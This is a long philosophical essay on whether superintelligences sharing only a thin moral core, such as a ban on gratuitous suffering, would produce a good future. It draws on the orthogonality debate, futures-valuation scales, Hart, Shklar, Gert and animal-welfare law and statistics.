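# Would partial moral agreement among superintelligences secure a good future?

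## The scenario and the ideas it depends on

Partial moral convergence is agreement among reflective agents on some moral truths but not on all of what makes a future good. The idea matters mostly because of superintelligences, minds that outdo the best humans at almost every task. If several of them existed, they would probably hold most of the power over the long-term future, so much would depend on their values. Partial convergence falls between the outcome some people hope for, in which minds this capable work out all of morality and act on it, and the one others expect, in which they agree on nothing moral.

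Suppose that superintelligent agents, regardless of who built them or how, reflect for a long time and come to agree on a few moral principles, which they act on. They agree, for example, that pointless suffering is bad, so none of them will torture anyone for fun. These shared principles are the thin core. The agents have nothing else moral in common. Each keeps its own final goals, which are things it wants for their own sake. One agent wants as many proved theorems as possible, and another wants to fill space with a certain kind of crystal. How good is the future they make?

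### How much agreement the orthogonality thesis allows

The usual reason for doubting that intelligent minds would agree on anything moral is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any end. His examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that wants to maximise the number of paperclips. He allowed a few exceptions. A system with very little intelligence might be unable to hold very complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid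 and could rewrite itself would not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis leaves room for moral truth. Bostrom argued that even if there are moral facts, and they move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a Tuesday, and so prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still be very good at getting what he wants. The thesis is also a claim about which agents are possible. It leaves open which ones will actually exist, and any argument for a thin core has to be about those.

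Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* distinguishes two ways of denying the orthogonality thesis. "Convergence" means that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" means only that there are large categories of goals that no such superintelligence could have. A thin core needs a claim closer to incompleteness. It excludes goals that consist in breaking the core, such as maximising suffering, but allows an agent to pursue theorems, crystals or paperclips by permitted means.

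Armstrong's main argument is much stronger against his strong claim, full convergence, than against his weak one, Incompleteness. Any builder with goal G has good reason to make sure its creation keeps G, so full convergence would require those efforts to fail for almost every G. He conceded that the argument has less force against Incompleteness, since it is more plausible that some kinds of goal are out of reach, but he also held that Incompleteness, if true, already contradicts orthogonality. Someone who believes in a thin core and wants to keep the orthogonality thesis can reply that the excluded region is small enough for "more or less any goal" to remain possible, or that the core describes the agents that will in fact arise, not all possible ones. Either reply gets harder to defend as the core gets bigger.

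The thesis is still disputed. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates it in a modest form, saying that training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the moral good. By contrast, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls an absolute separation of intelligence from values unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, which makes evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden". An essay of April 2026, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, grants that a mind with any goal is logically possible but argues that competition favours agents whose goals lead them to gain intelligence and keep their options open. Such selection could make superintelligences resemble one another without making them moral, and the essay explicitly offers no guarantee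 that they would be compatible with humans.

An older criticism comes closer to supporting a thin core of moral agreement. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argued that nobody can program a complex final goal in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn its goal. He thought that learning a final goal means reasoning about it by making one's aims and beliefs cohere, and that this gives ethics some influence over the goal. He also reported an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula bent on maximising suffering. If Gibbard is right, coherence alone does not rule out the goal of maximising suffering, which even the thinnest core would have to exclude.

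### Where agreement might come from, and four ways it can be partial

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) defines moral realism as the view that there are objective facts about value, true whatever anyone thinks. If realism is right, agents might agree because they have discovered the same facts, much as mathematicians on different planets would find the same theorems. Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no such facts. An anti-realist who speaks of the correct morality therefore means something like the preferences she would have after ideal reflection. If anti-realism is right, agents will agree only where their starting points and ways of reflecting happen to lead to the same conclusions.

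A thin core is possible on either view, but not guaranteed. Sekatskaya (2026), who uses the comparison with mathematics in *Against Coercion*, thinks realism would give humans and AI only "a decent chance" of sharing their values.

Moral agreement can fall short in content, motivation, weight or reach. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, covers reach, content and motivation in its discussion of whether convergence will be widespread, accurate and motivational. Weight needs separate treatment because a moral truth can motivate an agent only slightly.

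In the simplest case, agreement is partial in its content, so the agents accept some moral truths and not others. They may all hold that agony is bad but share no view on whether knowledge, friendship or the creation of new happy lives is good. Forethought warns that this kind of agreement can look larger than it is. People with quite different theories of wellbeing agree today that health is good, largely because health helps with nearly everything. If they had the technology to design lives to order, they would want different lives. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter would aim for undifferentiated bliss, in which there may be few preferences left to satisfy, while someone who values satisfied preferences would aim for something else.

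An agent can also believe a moral truth and do nothing about it. Much of the orthogonality debate is about this gap between belief and motivation. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) describes a superintelligence that gives the best answers yet to the question of what it ought to do and writes excellent ethics papers, but doesn't care about acting morally. If it wants only paperclips, its moral knowledge gives it no reason to change that goal, since doing so would normally mean fewer paperclips.

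Philosophers called internalists will object that this is impossible, because a sincere moral judgement always carries some motivation. Externalists deny the link. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Dung cites, about 41 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism and about 45 per cent externalism. They were less divided on realism, with 65 per cent for and 26 per cent against. Dung replies that internalism would not protect anyone. It is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so its truth would not stop a machine from calling killing wrong and then turning everybody into paperclips. A strict internalist would conclude only that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

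A forum post, *the domain of orthogonality*, tries to close the gap with another argument. If moral truths motivate by themselves, and if predicting human behaviour requires grasping them, then a machine that has to plan around humans will learn morality and be moved by it. The post admits an exception for an agent so powerful that nothing people do affects it, which fairly describes a superintelligence that has already overpowered humanity. It also isn't obvious that a machine must make moral judgements in order to predict them, since an anthropologist can learn what a community holds sacred without coming to worship it.

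Motivational convergence is the stronger condition that agents converge in what they are moved to do as well as in what they believe. The scenario assumes it, so the agents act on the core. This generous assumption sharpens the question about the future's value, because any remaining loss cannot be due to hypocrisy.

Agreement is partial in weight when the agents act on the core only if doing so takes little away from their other goals. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers a helpful analogy, a tool lent on the condition that the borrower break a certain rule only if the gain exceeds a fixed amount. For a core against suffering, one could write the agent's aim as G − λS, where G measures success at its own goal, S is the amount of suffering it causes, and λ is the weight it gives each unit of suffering. The agent will cause a unit of suffering whenever doing so adds more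 than λ to G. If λ is very large, the agent behaves almost as if causing suffering were forbidden, but if λ is small, it avoids causing suffering only when that takes little away from G.

Forethought gives some weight to the argument that great wealth would solve this, because rich agents can follow their scruples and still have plenty left, but finds it limited. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that yield. This is weak evidence about humans and weaker still about machines. But an agent that always wants more paperclips always has a use for more resources, so each concession to the core means fewer paperclips, however rich the agent gets.

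Reach depends on how many of the agents share the core and how powerful those agents are. Forethought considers cases in which perhaps only one person in a million, weighted by power, comes to the right moral view and acts on it. What such a minority could gain by bargaining is a separate question. Incomplete reach seems especially harmful when the core consists of prohibitions, because a single agent outside the core can bring about what all the others have renounced. Agents who want to create something good can still do so with their own share of the resources.

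The simplest version of the scenario assumes full motivation, full weight and full reach, so only the content of the moral agreement is partial. This version is the most favourable to the core.

### A scale for futures

Two contested claims about human values make even that version worrying. The first, complexity of value, is that a few simple principles cannot capture what humans value. The second, fragility of value, is that a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values would contain little of value by the right ones. This second claim is imprecise without a way to measure how little.

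In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill score futures on a scale where near-term extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. They take the best feasible future to be what humanity would achieve at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future scores at least 0.5.

Extinction has value 0, the best feasible future has value 1, and gambles between the two define the values in between. Suppose that getting some future F for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so F is also worth p. For example, a future worth 0.3 is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future with a 70 per cent chance of extinction. The method assumes that one can rank all such prospects consistently.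 This assumption is false on some moral views, for instance those on which certain futures can't be compared, and Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly leave those views aside.

By the same reasoning, futures worse than extinction score below zero. If a 50–50 gamble between such a future, F, and the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction, then F scores −1.

A future can score low on this scale and still be very pleasant. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to live much as they like, with no war and hardly any suffering, even among animals. They think it could fall far short of 0.5. If it scored 0.1, an 11 per cent chance of the best feasible future and an 89 per cent chance of extinction would be better than having that utopia for certain. Many readers will find this hard to accept, and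 Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their view is not intuitively obvious. They add that someone can think the gamble is the better prospect and still think it very wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

### Goal G within core C

The scenario also needs a description of how an agent combines the core with its own aims, and Nozick provides its form. An agent that pursues a goal G within a set of constraints C rules out every action that violates C, then picks the remaining action that best serves G.

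He contrasted this with a view that puts the constraints inside the goal. Someone who aims to minimise violations of rights may punish an innocent man to calm a murderous mob that would do worse, while someone who treats rights as constraints will not. The same distinction applies to suffering. An agent constrained not to cause suffering will cause none, but may do nothing about suffering it finds already happening far away, whereas an agent whose goal is to minimise suffering will intervene everywhere and may inflict some to prevent more. Agents could agree that suffering is bad and still disagree about whether to minimise it or only avoid causing it.

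In the constrained form, G alone determines the choice among permitted actions. A crystal-maker bound by a core against suffering may leave a universe of crystals with nobody in it to suffer, and such a future sits at or near 0 on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale. An agent with the same core whose goal happened to be the flourishing of conscious beings might produce a future close to 1.

This supports the first of two rival answers to how good the future would be, which is that the core is nearly worthless. The core keeps the future's value from falling far below zero, but whether that value gets close to 1 depends on other goals, and there is no particular reason why those goals would raise it that far. The second answer is that the core is most of what matters. On some moral views, preventing terrible suffering counts for far more than adding good things. A core could also be about something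 other than suffering. Agents who agreed only to respect existing people's rights or preferences would have to leave room for much of what those people care about.

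## Agreeing on what is forbidden and agreeing on what is worth creating

A prohibition divides futures into permitted and forbidden ones, while an ideal ranks them from better to worse. Adding prohibitions leaves fewer permitted futures but does not rank those that remain. In theory, an agent could reach the best future through prohibitions alone, but some of them would have to be ideals worded as bans, such as "do not leave a habitable galaxy without flourishing life".

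An agent can usually obey every prohibition at once by doing nothing. Refraining from torture, for example, never interferes with refraining from theft. But ideals about what to create compete for resources, because matter used for concert halls can't also be used for monasteries.

All four of the futures below comply with a core that forbids torture, killing, theft and fraud. In the empty universe, nobody killed anyone, and the last people chose not to have children.

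| Future | A goal G that would select it | Place on the 0-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| An empty universe | Leaving matter undisturbed | 0 |
| A universe of insentient machinery | Proving as many theorems as possible | At or near 0 |
| A modest happy civilisation on one planet | Keeping Earth's people safe and content | Above 0, but moral views disagree about how far |
| A vast flourishing civilisation | The flourishing of conscious beings | Close to 1 |

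The core gives an agent no reason to prefer any of these to the others, so the choice depends on G. The differences in value between them can be enormous. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that, at least on views that add up everyone's wellbeing, filling the galaxy with flourishing life could be worth billions of times as much as never leaving the solar system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* describes two more possible examples, neither of which needs to hurt anyone. One is a mind that replays a single highly optimised experience until the end of time. The other is an optimiser that makes genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible. He argues that valuable things come about because something that values them acts to create them. That is probably too strong as a universal rule, since agents sometimes produce good things by accident,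 but an agent that wants theorems has no particular reason to produce friendship.

### Why evils seem easier to agree on

Several philosophers have argued that people agree more readily about evils than about ideals. If they are right, we should expect partial convergence to produce a thin core made mostly of prohibitions. But their reasons draw on facts about human beings, some of which would not hold for superintelligences.

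In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, the philosopher Karl Popper advised reformers to fight concrete evils rather than pursue abstract goods. He thought people could agree fairly easily on the worst evils because those evils already exist. The poor, the sick and the oppressed experience them every day and can describe them to everyone else. We know ideal societies only from the dreams of poets and prophets, so we have little to examine and argue about.

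This point about evidence may not apply to superintelligences. A superintelligence that has never suffered would know pain only by description, as people know utopias. It might also model an ideal society in enough detail to make it as concrete as a famine. Popper's argument also concerns present evils, so it applies less to a future without poverty and disease. And he didn't think that reason forces anyone to reject evil. He wrote that some people love violence and that no scientific argument can prove them wrong.

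The political theorist Judith Shklar concluded in *Putting Cruelty First* (1982) that people who mostly agree about right and wrong still differ enormously in how they rank the vices. A Catholic friend of hers, for example, thought cruelty a dreadful vice but refused to call it the worst one, because for him the worst sins were offences against God. These differences matter to a thin core whenever two of its prohibitions conflict.

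Shklar traced the decision to put cruelty first to the essayist Montaigne, who was instantly revolted by the sight of it. A machine may lack this reaction. Fear is another human motive for agreeing. Hall (2023), in *Complacent and Conservative?*, reconstructs Shklar's view that rulers are so much stronger than the ruled that everyone has some reason to fear government all the time. Humans would have that reason in a world run by superintelligences, but the superintelligences, whose agreement counts, would be the ones holding power.

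Shklar also defines cruelty narrowly, as deliberately inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear. Hall notes that Shklar later widened the definition to include emotional pain, and pain that the strong inflict for any purpose. Even the wider definition leaves out unintended suffering, so it would not count a crystal-maker as cruel if its factories tormented millions of small minds as a side effect.

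### Rules for beings who have to sleep

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason that doesn't rely on revulsion. In the chapter *Laws and Morals* of *The Concept of Law*, he argued that any society whose members want to survive must have certain rules, which he called the minimum content of natural law. These rules restrict violence, protect some form of property and make promises binding. Most of them forbid actions rather than require help. Hart derived them from five truisms about human life, and we can check whether each also holds for superintelligences.

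People are vulnerable to attack, but Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined humans with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, who drew their food from the air. They would not need rules against violence and theft in the way we do. A superintelligence with copies of itself in many places is closer to Hart's crabs than any human is, although a rival superintelligence might still be able to destroy it.

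People are also roughly equal in power. "Even the strongest must sleep at times," Hart wrote, so nobody can dominate everyone else for long without help. He allowed that there might have been beings far stronger than the rest and better able to do without sleep, who might gain much from aggression and little from restraint. A superintelligence among humans fits this description fairly well, though several superintelligences might still be roughly equal to one another.

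Hart's third truism, limited altruism, applies to the agents in the scenario, since each has its own goals and shares only a thin core with the others. Scarcity applies too, because even a universe contains finite matter, and an agent that always wants more crystals will always be short of it. His last truism is that people's understanding and willpower are limited, so some will break rules that benefit everyone, and societies need sanctions to stop them. Superintelligences might have better self-control, but they would still need some assurance that the others will follow the rules. Hart pointed out that sanctions stop working once the rule-breakers are stronger than those who uphold the rules.

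These conditions would probably give superintelligences a reason to respect one another's territory and keep promises to one another. They give them much less reason to protect humans, animals or simpler digital minds. Hart argued that a viable society must offer mutual restraint to some of its members but needn't offer it to all, and slave-owning societies did not. On his account, the minimum content of natural law is therefore compatible with horrors for those outside the protected group. Among superintelligences, it might resemble a treaty between great powers more than a shared conviction that suffering is bad.

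This makes human agreement about evils weaker evidence that superintelligences would agree about them. It doesn't refute the scenario, which assumes that the agents hold the core as a moral conviction and act on it.

### What makes a prohibition easy to accept

One reason to expect humans to agree on prohibitions applies fairly well to machines too. *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory* (Gert, 2011) divides common morality into moral rules and moral ideals. The rules prohibit causing harms such as death, pain and disability, and everyone must obey them except in special circumstances. Under the ideals, people should prevent or relieve harm when they can, but they don't have to do so all the time. Gert thought rational people would want this division because a rule against causing harm rarely interferes with what they want to do, while a strict requirement to relieve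 all harm would leave them no freedom to pursue their own projects.

An agent with goal G can reason the same way. A theorem-prover can refrain from torture with almost no loss to its goal, but accepting someone else's ideal means giving up resources it could have used to prove theorems. So agents with very different goals would plausibly find it easier to agree on prohibitions than on ideals. But prohibitions are easier to agree on because they barely affect what the agents pursue, so such an agreement does little to make the future good. Gert's system was never meant to choose one best course of action. According to the abstract of Gert (1998), it always provides "a range of morally acceptable options".

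Gert wrote that common morality guides beings who are vulnerable, and so need its protection, and fallible, and so need rules. Infallible beings would need only a statement of morality's purposes. Superintelligences that made few mistakes might therefore replace the rule against causing harm with its purpose, minimising harm. That would be a more demanding and perhaps more dangerous core, since a being that minimises harm may cause some harm to prevent more.

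The political theorist Michael Walzer made a related complaint about Shklar's approach in *On Negative Politics*. People who build a wall against tyranny are defending something behind it, such as families, religions or plans for a life, and the wall doesn't create those things. His example was Eastern Europe after communism. Many economists expected markets to appear once governments lifted restrictions on business, but lifting them did not produce entrepreneurs, who need habits and skills that take time to form. Walzer thought "liberal" in the negative sense works best as an adjective, as in "liberal monarchist" or "liberal socialist", where the noun names the aim.

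Hall considers an earlier reply to Walzer decisive, and reads Shklar as urging a way of looking at politics rather than a complete theory. That may well be enough to defend Shklar, who was writing for societies already full of people with their own plans and wanted them to be able to make decisions without fear. But superintelligences could keep the same prohibitions in a universe where only the machines have plans.

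### Is ruling out the worst futures most of the work?

A defender of the thin core can accept all this and still argue that the prohibitions secure most of the value at stake. The worst possible futures, with suffering on an astronomical scale, may be far more bad than the best ones are good. If so, an agreement that only prevents the worst futures is worth more than any later improvement.

The size of this effect depends on the probability p that the future would be a hell without the core, and on the number of times w that a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness. Suppose that without the core any future that isn't a hell would be worth 0, that the best feasible future is worth 1, and that a hell would contain as much suffering as the best feasible future contains happiness. A hell is then worth −w, and the expected value of the future without the core is −pw. A core that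 reliably excludes hells raises this to 0, a gain of pw. Giving the agents the right goals as well would raise it from 0 to 1. So the core provides more than half of the total gain if pw is greater than 1, that is, if p is greater than 1/w.

In a footnote, MacAskill gives a personal estimate that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bads like suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods like happiness. At a weight of 4, the chance of a hell would have to exceed 25 per cent for the core to secure most of the value at stake. At a weight of 10, it would have to exceed 10 per cent, and at a weight of 100, only 1 per cent. On views that give suffering overriding weight, an even smaller chance would be enough.

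MacAskill also expects agents to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. This seems right for agents like the crystal-maker, which doesn't value suffering in itself. Hells would more likely come from agents that want suffering for its own sake, threaten others with it, or run huge numbers of miserable minds for some other purpose. The core most clearly excludes the agents that want suffering, but they may also be the rarest.

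The reply also works only if the prohibitions exclude the bad futures in practice, which depends largely on what counts as gratuitous suffering and who counts as a victim. Shklar recalls Montesquieu's satire on Europeans who enslaved Africans and decided that their victims could not be human, because otherwise people might suspect that they themselves were not Christians. They could then condemn cruelty to human beings while continuing to enslave Africans. Agents that classed digital minds as mere software could do the same on a far larger scale. According to Hall, Shklar also allowed cruelty where it was necessary to prevent greater cruelty, and agents that threaten one another might often claim that exception.

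If all these conditions hold, the thin core is extremely valuable, perhaps more valuable than anything else the agents could agree on, because it prevents a hell. But it still leaves the future at about 0 in the calculation, since an empty universe has no more value when the alternative was terrible.

### Adding a duty to help

Agreement about evils can produce duties to act as well as prohibitions. Popper, for example, wanted governments to guarantee everyone a minimum income, build hospitals and fight illiteracy. A shared moral core could likewise include a duty to aid, and the result would depend on how strong that duty is and who benefits from it.

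If aid is merely encouraged, as in Gert's moral ideals, an agent will help when it has to give up little or nothing to do so, and G will still determine almost everything. A firmer duty to keep every existing person healthy and secure would do more. As long as people go on having children and the duty covers those children, it rules out the empty universe and the one containing only machinery. It could secure the outcome in the table where a modest civilisation is surrounded by crystals. On the view that MacAskill and Moorhouse call "easygoing liberalism", where abundance and freedom to live as one likes are basically enough, such a future could already be mostly great. On views that add up wellbeing across the universe, it would lack nearly all the value it could have had.

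A stronger duty to aid doesn't necessarily help. An agent with an unlimited duty to relieve suffering would put its own projects aside until it had relieved all the suffering it could reach, then go back to making crystals. Unless the core rules this out, the duty also gives the agent a reason to prefer that nobody new is born, since it may later have to help them.

To get to the vast flourishing civilisation, the core would need to include a duty to create good things. If value grows in proportion to the resources devoted to it, a future in which this duty covers a tenth of all resources scores about 0.1, and a mostly-great future requires the duty to cover at least half. If extra resources add less and less value, a much smaller share could be enough. In both cases, the agents would have to agree on what to create, and agents with different theories of wellbeing probably would not.

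## How an agent's other goals decide which suffering is gratuitous

Agents who accept the thin core's ban on pointless suffering still have to decide which suffering is pointless. Philosophers of religion call such suffering gratuitous, and they have defined it carefully because it is central to the problem of evil, the question of how a perfectly good and all-powerful God could allow so much suffering. In a 1979 paper, William Rowe treated suffering as gratuitous if God could have prevented it without losing a greater good or allowing an evil equally bad or worse. His best-known example is a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and suffers for days before it dies, with no apparent benefit to anyone.

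Rowe's full wording also covers goods that depend on allowing either a particular evil or another just as bad. Suppose a medical trial needs one of two equally painful injections. The researchers could skip either one but not both, so the pain isn't gratuitous. Pruss (2026), in *Rowe's argument from evil revisited*, points out that this clause makes another of Rowe's clauses redundant, because a good that depends on a particular evil also depends on "this evil or one just as bad".

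The definition works only for someone who has a list of goods and a way of comparing them with suffering. The pain of an operation is gratuitous unless health or a longer life is on the list. Rowe could leave the list open, since a perfectly good God would have the right one. The agents in the scenario share no such list. If the crystal-maker counts crystals as a good, suffering in its factories isn't gratuitous whenever it leads to enough extra crystals, so the crystal-maker can sincerely accept the core and continue causing it. Even torture for fun isn't gratuitous if the torturer's fun is on the list, so the core must at least exclude that fun from the list.

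One could object that wanting something isn't the same as thinking it good. The crystal-maker might admit that crystals have no moral value, and then suffering for the sake of crystals is gratuitous even by its own standards. But then the agents need to agree on which goods can justify suffering, and they agree on nothing moral besides the core. If they recognize no such goods, the core forbids all suffering except where it prevents something at least as bad. Agents with unrelated goals have less reason to accept this much stricter principle, because it could interfere a great deal with what they want.

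The agents might instead forbid only suffering that all of them consider gratuitous. The theorem-prover and the crystal-maker each condemn suffering that serves only the other's goal, but this rule would allow it because one of them finds it useful. Every agent with a new goal adds another exemption, until the shared prohibition covers only suffering that is useful to nobody.

### A tie-breaker or a price

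An agent that wants to prevent gratuitous suffering, and counts its own goal G as a good, could follow either of two rules. Under the tie-breaker rule, it reduces suffering only when doing so leaves G unaffected. Under the trade-off rule, it maximises G − λS, where S is the amount of suffering, so it accepts a loss of up to λ units of G for each unit of suffering it prevents.

Suppose plan A yields 100.01 units of G and 1,000 units of suffering, while plan B yields 100 units of G and no suffering. An agent that uses the tie-breaker picks A because it yields slightly more G. Under the price rule, A is worth 100.01 − 1,000λ and B is worth 100, so the agent picks B only if λ exceeds 0.00001. An agent with a λ of 0.000001 would cause all 1,000 units of suffering to increase G by 0.01%, and it could still truthfully say that it thinks suffering is bad and would prefer less of it.

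If both plans were a billion times larger, the threshold for λ would be the same, so an agent with λ below it would make the same choice and cause a trillion units of suffering.

Exact ties must be rare for an agent that always wants more. Two plans for using a galaxy will hardly ever produce the same number of crystals, and even checking a plan for suffering takes computing power that could have gone into crystals. The tie-breaker works much better for agents with limited goals. A crystal-maker that wanted only 100 units would see A and B as tied and would pick B. So would one that ignored any difference in G smaller than 0.1, although it would in effect be giving up to 0.1 units of G per decision.

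Agreeing on a number for λ wouldn't be enough either, because λ is measured in units of G per unit of suffering. Giving up a thousandth of a theorem to prevent a unit of suffering is a different trade-off from giving up a thousandth of a tonne of crystal. The agents would need a common unit, perhaps the share of its resources that each gives up, and a common way of measuring suffering. Until they settle all this, their agreement that gratuitous suffering is bad decides only the cases in which suffering gains the agent nothing.

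### Unnecessary suffering in law

Many human legal systems have long applied a similar principle by making it a crime to cause animals unnecessary suffering, and courts have to decide what "unnecessary" means.

An early English example is *Ford v. Wiley* (1889). Wiley, a Norfolk farmer, had his men cut the horns off thirty-two oxen, close to the skull, with a common saw. One of the men said that the animals' cries could have been heard a mile away and that he would never do it again. Without horns, the cattle sold for 20 to 40 shillings more, took up less room in a yard and could no longer gore one another. Local magistrates acquitted Wiley. On appeal to the Queen's Bench Division, Lord Coleridge and Mr Justice Hawkins held that the magistrates should have convicted him.

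Hawkins defined cruelty as causing suffering without necessity, meaning without good reason. Wiley could have cut off only the tips of the horns, which hurt far less and, according to several vets, stopped cattle from butting. He could also have bought naturally hornless cattle for slightly more money. But Coleridge didn't think a lack of alternatives would have been enough to justify the operation. "There must be proportion between the object and the means," he wrote. The judges therefore weighed the pain against the money, and ruled that 40 shillings a head was too little to justify that much pain.

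Other judges set a lower standard for necessity. In 1885 an Irish court had allowed dehorning on what Hawkins considered substantially the same facts. One of its judges reasoned that the pain wasn't unnecessary if it helped owners get their animals ready for slaughter faster or more cheaply. Scottish judges also allowed the practice, one of them because he thought the statute left farmers to manage their own affairs. In May 1891, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a Norfolk MP complained that five Irish judges had just declared dehorning legal, while the English ruling was seriously affecting farming in his county.

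Some of this disagreement was about facts. Coleridge doubted that the Irish judges would have called the pain "very temporary" if they had heard the evidence he heard. Superintelligences would presumably resolve such disputes, but they would still have to decide how much benefit would justify a given amount of pain.

Even the strict English judges took the main use of cattle for granted, and neither considered whether people needed to eat beef. Coleridge counted as necessary whatever made an animal fit for "its ordinary use". He thought castrating bulls and horses was lawful if done properly, because people in England could not keep the animals otherwise.

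The modern law is more detailed but has much the same structure. Under section 4 of the UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, anyone who causes a protected animal unnecessary suffering commits an offence if they knew, or should have known, that the animal would suffer. Protected animals are, roughly, domesticated or captive vertebrates. The relevant considerations include:

- whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering
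- whether the conduct complied with relevant laws, licences or official codes of practice
- whether it had a legitimate purpose, such as benefiting the animal or protecting people, property or other animals
- whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose
- whether a reasonably competent and humane person would have acted that way

The section assigns no weights to these, so courts have to choose λ themselves. Section 9 adds a duty to meet an animal's needs, but courts may consider "any lawful purpose for which the animal is kept". Killing an animal humanely is not an offence under either section.

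The legal scholar Gary Francione thinks this approach makes the prohibition nearly empty. In *Animal welfare and society*, Francione (2022) argues that most people could live healthily without animal products, so their real reasons for eating them are taste, convenience and habit. He says people ask whether the suffering of farm animals is necessary "given a use that is not necessary", rather than whether it is necessary at all. In *A Response to Adam Roberts* (1996), he noted that American farmers may castrate, brand and dehorn cattle without anaesthetic, because these practices help to produce food, but may not let the same cattle starve for no good reason. Some apparently humane rules even save money. For example, stunning large animals before slaughter protects workers from injury and carcasses from damage. If Francione is right, the law is close to a tie-breaker, with the profitable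 use of animals as G.

*Ford v. Wiley* is awkward for him, because dehorning was profitable and the court condemned it anyway. Modern farming supports him much better. In *US Factory Farming Estimates* (2024), Anthis estimates that 99 per cent of American farmed animals live in factory farms, ranging from about 75 per cent of cows to over 99.9 per cent of chickens raised for meat. The Sentience Institute, a research group, estimates that 74 per cent of farmed land animals and nearly all farmed fish worldwide live in factory farms, but warns that these figures are very uncertain. Humans slaughter more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year, according to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*. Cruelty to animals is a felony in every US state, but the charitable funder Open Philanthropy notes that such laws typically exempt farm animals.

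Most people say they object to what happens on these farms. Our World in Data's *Most people care about farm animals* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 British adults in which 96 per cent rejected keeping pigs for several weeks in cages too small to turn around in. About 60 per cent of British sows spend weeks at a time in such cages, and around 90 per cent of British adults still eat meat or fish. In Faunalytics' survey *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* (2025), 71 to 85 per cent of Americans called each standard practice it asked about unacceptable.

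A tiny λ for farm animals probably explains part of the gap between what people say in surveys and what they eat, since changing one's diet is harder than answering a survey. Ignorance matters too. According to Our World in Data, most American consumers believe the meat they buy comes from animals raised in good conditions. A superintelligence would know what went on in its own factories, so human behaviour may be a poor guide to how much suffering it would knowingly accept.

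### Do such laws tighten over time?

Adam Roberts, whose review Francione answered in 1996, argued that welfare laws stop the worst cruelty and that animals would be worse off without them. Francione replied that there was no evidence the laws had eliminated any cruelty. The first such law dates from 1641, in the Massachusetts Bay Colony, and he thought people were now using more animals, in more horrific ways, than ever.

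This goes too far. The UK government (2010) reported that courts found 896 people guilty in 2009 of causing unnecessary suffering to animals. Francione could answer that many of these people may have caused suffering with no economic purpose, which he agrees the law forbids. But the law also forbids some things that people profit from or enjoy. The 2006 Act bans animal fights without any test of necessity, though people make money from them and pay to watch. It also bans docking dogs' tails, except for medical treatment and for certain working dogs.

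Standards on farms have risen too. Our World in Data's *Three-quarters of eggs produced in the United Kingdom are free-range* shows that free-range eggs went from 10 per cent of British production in 1996 to 75 per cent in 2025. Battery cages, which gave each hen about as much space as a sheet of A4 paper, became illegal in 2012. Slightly roomier cages are still legal, so some of the change must have come from what shops and their customers chose to buy.

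People can come to give animal suffering more weight, and this seems to happen most easily where no one gains much from the suffering. Farmers cut the tails of around 85 per cent of British piglets, some 7.7 million animals a year, and it is hard to believe that this hurts a piglet much less than it hurts a puppy. Unlike docking puppies, though, docking piglets reduces tail-biting in crowded pens, and roomier pens would cost money. Dehorning has a similar history. Farmers now burn away the horn buds of about 90 per cent of British calves, which is less painful than sawing off grown horns but still causes acute pain.

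A rise in the price λ doesn't guarantee less suffering, either. As Forethought points out, factory farming did not exist in 1900. It spread during a century in which concern for animals probably grew. If λ doubles while a new technology makes each unit of suffering ten times as useful, an agent following the price rule may well cause more suffering than before. Superintelligences would presumably invent such technologies much faster than humans do.

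### Suffering that would be useful to a superintelligence

A superintelligence has no use for meat, but it might have other uses for minds that can suffer. We don't know whether digital minds can suffer, or whether minds that suffer would do any task better than minds that don't.

The crystal-maker might want billions of subordinate minds to run its mines and factories. Suppose that minds that feel something like pain when they make a mistake learn slightly faster than minds that get a painless error signal. The agent's choice is then like the one between plans A and B. Under the tie-breaker, it builds the workers that feel pain, and under the price rule, it builds them if they are productive enough.

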